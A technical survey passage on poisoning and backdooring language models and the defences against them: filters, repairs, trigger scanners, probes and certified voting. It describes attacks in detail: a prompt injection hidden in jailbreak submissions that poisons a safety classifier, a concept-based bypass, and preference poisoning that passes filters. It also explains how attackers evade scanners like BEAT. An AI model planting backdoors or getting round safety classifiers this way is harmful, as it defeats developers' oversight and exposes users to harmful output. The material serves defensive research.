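A defence that learns from real attacks takes some of its training data from attackers. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026; a different team from MetaPoison's) exploited this in rapid response, a defence in which a language model writes variants of newly reported jailbreaks and a classifier trains on them. They say that Anthropic uses rapid response in its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, its protections for more dangerous models, and that OpenAI has proposed similar systems for agents.

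The attacker can submit jailbreaks and edit them freely, as long as a judge model still accepts each one as a working attack. The attacker can't change the harmless examples, the labels or the training procedure. To influence the classifier, the attacker hides a prompt injection in a jailbreak and designs the injection to take effect only when a model is asked for variants. The submission looks like an ordinary jailbreak when the developer checks it, but the model asked to write variants instead writes text the attacker chose, which the pipeline then labels unsafe.

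Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama Guard 4, an open safety classifier from Meta with 12 billion parameters. Versions of Google's Gemini wrote the variants, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the task. The training set contained 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless conversations. Each submission produced three examples on average, so about 18 poisoned submissions were enough for a poisoning rate of 1%. (The paper's impact statement says a single submission expands into hundreds of examples, which doesn't match this set-up.)

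In the first attack, the attacker puts harmless text of one kind in the "unsafe" data so that the classifier learns to block that kind of text. At a 1% poisoning rate, the classifier flagged every multiple-choice question in the test, up from almost none. When the poison targeted professional law, it flagged 98% of harmless questions on that subject. Averaged over five subjects, it flagged 78% of harmless questions on the targeted subject and 5% of those on others. In one test aimed at a company's product, it flagged 98% of queries that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude.

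Such an attack could make a service useless for one group of customers while barely changing its overall error rate. It could also lead the developer to loosen the classifier, which would let more jailbreaks through. The attack's effect on harmless queries in general is less clear. The introduction gives a false-alarm rate of up to 88% with 1% poison, while the detailed results give 39% to 50% with 5%. The rate for a clean classifier is 1% to 3%.

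The second attack, which the researchers call the Omission Attack, makes the classifier miss real jailbreaks, although the attacker can add only examples labelled unsafe. The attacker picks a concept, such as Harry Potter, takes harmless queries that mention it, removes every mention, and gets the edited queries into the unsafe data. The training data then contains such queries labelled unsafe when the concept is missing and, occasionally, labelled safe when it is present, so the classifier learns to treat the concept as a sign of safety. The attacker can then add the concept to a harmful request to get it past the classifier.

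With 1% poison, the classifier missed 87% of plain harmful requests that included references to Harry Potter, compared with 6% for a clean classifier. It missed 55% of jailbreaks written by PAIR and reworked to include Harry Potter, while the clean classifier missed none. When the concept was instead asking for help with generative AI tools, the miss rate was 96%, and mentioning a tool that never appeared in the poison worked just as well. At most three of the harmless training conversations mentioned Harry Potter, so the classifier probably knew the concept mainly from pretraining. It missed only 15% of jailbreaks that had the characters' names scattered through them without a story. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoor depends on the concept and not just on particular words.

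They tested two remedies. In the first, a small Gemini model inspected each submission before anyone generated variants from it. It missed 10% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker who needs 18 poisoned submissions to get through would have to send about 175. Using the attack template that was hardest to detect, which the model missed 24% of the time, the attacker would need to send only about 75. Cleaning the flagged submissions worked poorly, because 35% ended up empty and 56% still contained traces of the injection. Discarding them would be safer, though the developer would lose some examples of new jailbreaks.

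The second remedy was to have Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injections, write the variants. This cut the false-alarm rate for professional law from 98% to zero. The researchers tested it only on that attack, with injections they hadn't adapted to the new model. Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta SecAlign on a different task, so an adaptive attacker might well succeed here too. A model that can only paraphrase might be harder to hijack, but Huang and colleagues expect it would write less useful variants.

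Preventing the injection would block the route the researchers studied, because the judge would reject harmless text submitted openly as a jailbreak, but it wouldn't make the classifier itself resistant. When the researchers put the altered queries straight into the training data, the Omission Attack still worked on both Llama Guard 4 and the much smaller Prompt Guard 2. A developer can look for the first attack by testing each updated classifier on harmless queries sorted by subject and format, where a jump from almost zero to 98% would be obvious. The Omission Attack is harder to find this way, because a tester would have to combine a harmful request with the right concept, and the attacker could have chosen almost any concept.

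## Filters, repairs and guarantees against poisoned data

Adversarial training stops some poisons but misses many, so developers also use defences designed for poisoning. They can filter the data before training, or inspect and repair the model afterwards. They can also change the training procedure so that a limited number of bad examples provably cannot change an answer.

### Filtering the data

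The simplest filters look at the text, for example for words that are far more common in new data than in a trusted sample. Others look at a model's internal representations of the examples. Poisoned examples all teach the same behaviour, so their representations may resemble one another and differ from the rest. In activation clustering, the developer sorts the representations into groups and looks for a small, separate one. The spectral signatures method finds the direction v along which the representations vary most, and scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

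score = ((h − h̄) · v)²

where h is the example's representation and h̄ is the average. The developer then discards the examples with the highest scores.

Suppose 95% of the data is clean and centred on 0 along v, 5% is poison centred on 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The average score is about 1.0 for clean examples and 15.4 for poisoned ones, so the filter finds most of the poison. If the poison is centred on 0.5 instead, the averages are 1.0 and 1.2, and the filter mostly throws away clean data.

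An attacker who knows how a filter works will try to get poisoned data past it. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did this to simple classifiers in "Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" (2018), by placing poisoned examples where outlier filters would accept them. In 2023, Qi and colleagues designed backdoors whose poisoned images don't form a separate cluster in the network's representations. Their attacker also adds the trigger to some images with correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and its representations of poisoned and clean images overlap.

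### Poison with nothing visible to filter

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters against text that shows no sign of its purpose. They told a language model to favour a person, country or religion, had it write short answers to ordinary instructions, and deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, named the target when asked for its favourites in 50 different ways.

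| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control: 10% deleted at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, compared with a clean version of the data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model that knows the attack and the target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
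| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, which looks for examples that are easy to separate from the rest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the same poisons | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions, differences of ten points mean little. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the strongest defences marginal, which undersells paraphrasing, since it cut the Reagan figure by more than two-thirds. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely. But no defence stopped all four attacks, and the defender would not normally have examples of the poison to train a classifier on. (The 11 defences in the paper's abstract appear to include the random control.)

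The attacker in these tests also had an unusual advantage because every example in the dataset was poisoned. A filter that looks for a suspicious minority has no clean majority to compare it with. In a separate experiment, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number, and 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for simple backdoors. A version of the attack with a trigger used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000. The attack therefore suits someone who supplies a whole dataset more than someone who adds 250 documents to a large one.

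Filters did much better against cruder poison. Word counts and a language-model judge each caught every example that contained a nonsense trigger word. A judge given the attacker's code caught all the examples in two reconstructed attacks that hide information in harmless-looking answers. So filters are worth running, but a dataset that passes them may not be safe. Draganov and colleagues also questioned the trained models. A judge found something odd in every test of a model with the untriggered preference, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. This method worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger.

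### Repairing the model

If poison gets through, the developer can try to remove its effect. Clean fine-tuning, pruning and CROW all left AutoBackdoor's backdoors mostly working. Pruning helps only if the backdoor depends on weights that contribute little on clean data. CROW is a form of consistency regularisation, which assumes that a trigger makes a model's representations change abruptly between layers. It adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

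penalty = average over layers of [ 1 − cos(h at this layer, h at the previous layer) ]

If the representations at two successive layers have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the penalty is 0.05, and if the similarity drops to 0.5, the penalty is 0.5.

One difficulty is finding the part of the network to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switched the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it. Pruning the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

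*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless one. A detector that looks for representations unlike those of ordinary prompts could easily miss such a request. The experiments also found that words other than the original trigger activated the backdoors, much as Fu and colleagues had found in *PoisonBench*.

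Repairs work much better when the defender knows how the backdoor behaves. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tested repairs on a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model whose backdoor takes effect after the opening words of a refusal. Ordinary safety training lowered the attack success rate only from 98.6% to 98.1%. When the defender knew those opening words and trained the model to continue refusing after them, the rate fell to 4.3%, but the model's score on a strict instruction-following test also fell, from 74.9% to 60.6%. When the defender also knew the trigger, the attack success rate fell to zero and the test score to 53.2%. A real defender would have to guess the opening words, though a model's refusals often begin in only a few ways.

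*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a defence that does not require such knowledge. The developer adds a second backdoor and uses the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one to remove both. This works only if the two backdoors share mechanisms, which is less likely if the attacker has chosen an unusual trigger or behaviour.

Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, since some of the vulnerability may remain after a repair.

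### Reconstructing the trigger or the response

A scanner searches a finished model for evidence of a backdoor. In trigger inversion, the scanner works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme. The method assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. With long text triggers, the number of possible inputs quickly becomes too large to search.

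BAIT, one of TrojAI's best scanners for language models, searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. If a model has learned a fixed response, each token in it strongly predicts the next, even after prompts without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether the model then continues with high probability across many ordinary prompts. Its developers report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them poisoned. Because it doesn't need to find the trigger, BAIT also worked on backdoors that needed two separate phrases. An attacker could evade BAIT by choosing a behaviour with no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code.

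Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that relies on models memorising their poison. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 continuations under different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples, including the trigger.
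2. It groups similar continuations and extracts the pieces of text that recur.
3. It places each piece before a few ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 is

L(x) = average over prompts of [ γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence ]

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A low score suggests a trigger. The attention term measures how much the candidate affects the model's processing of the question that follows, which is surprisingly little for a real trigger. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next words. If it has eight equally likely choices, the entropy is 3 bits, but if a trigger makes one of two choices 99% likely, it is about 0.08 bits. The divergence term is low when the candidate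 makes the model's ordinary answer improbable.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. By the formula used earlier for planted poisons, zero false alarms on 13 models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The 41 models shared one trigger and one response, so they differed mainly in the underlying model and the fine-tuning method. On models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in five of six cases, though one of the five triggers didn't resemble the original.

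Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. The first three steps support this, but in step 4 they used a different test for each behaviour. For the code models, they used CodeQL to measure the share of insecure programs, which a developer would do only if they had thought to look for insecure code. They also report higher detection rates than BAIT on the three groups of models where both methods finished, although BAIT's developers might have tuned it better.

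### What the scanners assume about the attacker

The Microsoft scanner is designed to find backdoors that have a fixed trigger and were learned in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained their test models until they had thoroughly learned the poisoned examples, which probably made the examples easier to extract. A trigger that depends on meaning or style has no recurring phrase for the scanner to find, and a model poisoned during pretraining may memorise the examples less strongly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model's weights and may miss triggers that mark a model's ownership. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

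The scanner also benefits because an inexact version of the trigger can activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make a partial reconstruction useless, but they did not test this.

Scanners may still be able to narrow down triggers based on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model whose jailbreak required two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request. The method didn't recover the lines, but it produced a group of prompts about playing an archaic character. None of these set off the backdoor, so an automatic test like Microsoft's step 4 would have found nothing. A human auditor might have recognised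 the theme and investigated further.

A developer can also check prompts while the model is in use. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that linear probes predicted when its deliberately backdoored models would misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The company trained the probes on generic questions and answers about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without any information about the trigger.

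*Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents BEAT, which detects jailbreak triggers in prompts using only the model's answers. It combines each user's prompt with a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the model becomes more willing to answer the request, the prompt probably contains a trigger. When an attacker who knew the request trained the model to keep refusing it even after the trigger, BEAT's ROC-AUC fell to 0.42, worse than random guessing. Qi and colleagues used a similar trick, in which the attacker also teaches the model exceptions to the trigger's effect to evade the defender's check.

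The BEAT paper replies that the defender can keep the request secret and change it at random. An attacker who doesn't know the request would have to train the model to refuse a wide range of harmful requests even when the trigger is present, and the more requests this covers, the less useful the backdoor becomes. The paper does not report how BEAT performs against an attacker who covers only the requests the defender is most likely to use.

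### Guarantees from voting

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular output. One way to obtain a certificate is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote. Deep Partition Aggregation, a 2020 method, made this approach popular. Each training example belongs to only one part, so a poisoned example can affect only one model. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote.

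Suppose 36 of 50 models vote for one answer and 14 for another. Ten inserted examples can move at most ten votes, which leaves the result at 26 to 24. An eleventh could produce a tie. In general, if the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the result survives k changes to the data whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker, because the proof covers every possible choice of k examples. The guarantee also holds if the training data is already poisoned, since changing any k examples back would not have changed the result. But it applies to one prompt at a time, so a certificate for an ordinary question doesn't cover the same question with a trigger added. It also doesn't guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

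To survive 250 insertions, the number of documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack, the developer would need 501 models that all agree. Training them needn't take more computation than training one model on all the data, because each sees only a small part. Quality is a bigger problem, because dividing a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among 501 models gives each about 20 billion, which at 20 tokens per parameter suits a model with only 1 billion parameters. Every answer would also require running all 501. The parts have to be independent, too, and a poisoned page that other sites copy could end up in several parts and affect several models.

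### Certifying generated text

An answer from a language model is harder to certify than a single label. A changed token affects everything that follows it, and there are far too many possible answers to count votes for each. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between stability, which means an attacker can't change the text at all, and validity, which means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text, even if the wording changes in other ways.

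Guaranteeing validity, meaning that an attacker cannot force a particular token to be chosen, usually takes fewer models than guaranteeing that the choice will not change at all. Suppose 50 models vote on the next token, with 20 votes for A, 18 for B and 12 for C, and ties go against the attacker. The attacker can change the result by switching two votes from A to B, but must switch at least six to make C win, because C has to overtake both A and B. Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker must switch to make a particular token win.

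For a longer text, the models vote on each token before moving on to the next. The number of changes certified for the whole text is the smallest number certified for any of its tokens. If three tokens can withstand 9, 7 and 3 changes, the certificate for stability covers 3. The models can also vote on whole phrases, which takes fewer rounds, but the votes split if the models word the same idea differently. Another method covers several prompts or turns of a conversation together. An attacker then has to divide a limited number of poisoned examples among the prompts or turns, so the method can guarantee that a certain share of them stays safe, but it can't identify which ones.

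The largest test used an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct on each. For the median test prompt, they report that an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The combined models chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. Running them one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made answering about six times as fast, but reduced the median to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

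The figure of 249 needs an independent check. It implies that almost all 500 models agreed on at least half the prompts, although each had trained on only 100 examples. The paper's formula also appears to calculate how many votes the attacker's answer would end up with rather than how many it would need to gain. The two numbers are equal only if that answer starts with no votes. In a 30 to 20 vote, the formula gives at least 20, but changing six votes is enough. The experiments' code may calculate this correctly, in which case the figure is valid.

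A second set of tests covered preference learning on the public dataset HH-RLHF, with 20 parts and three models of 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Guarantee | Any 1 example changed | Any 9 examples changed |
|---|---|---|
| First token can't change | 86–95% of prompts | 10–46% |
| First token can't change, with a run-off between the top two choices | 100% | 42–62% |
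| Length of text that can't change, with a run-off | about 8 tokens | about 1 token |
| First token can't become the chosen harmful one | 100% | 26–55% |
| First token can't become the chosen harmful one, many prompts certified together | 100% | 93–99% |

The eight-token guarantee in the paper's abstract applies only if the attacker changes a single example. With 20 models, no vote can be certified against more than nine changed examples, and a few dozen were enough to plant a jailbreak backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

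Voting may also protect against attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla, after a trigger phrase. The attack's highest success rate fell from 49% for a single model to 6% for 20 models voting together. The certificate doesn't cover this attack, because the poison almost certainly reached all 20 parts of the data. One possible reason for the drop is that the voting models learned less from the poison, since each trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model.

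All these guarantees cover only the data used in fine-tuning or preference learning. The models that vote all start from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could make them all give the same bad answer, and their agreement would count as strong evidence of safety under the certificate.
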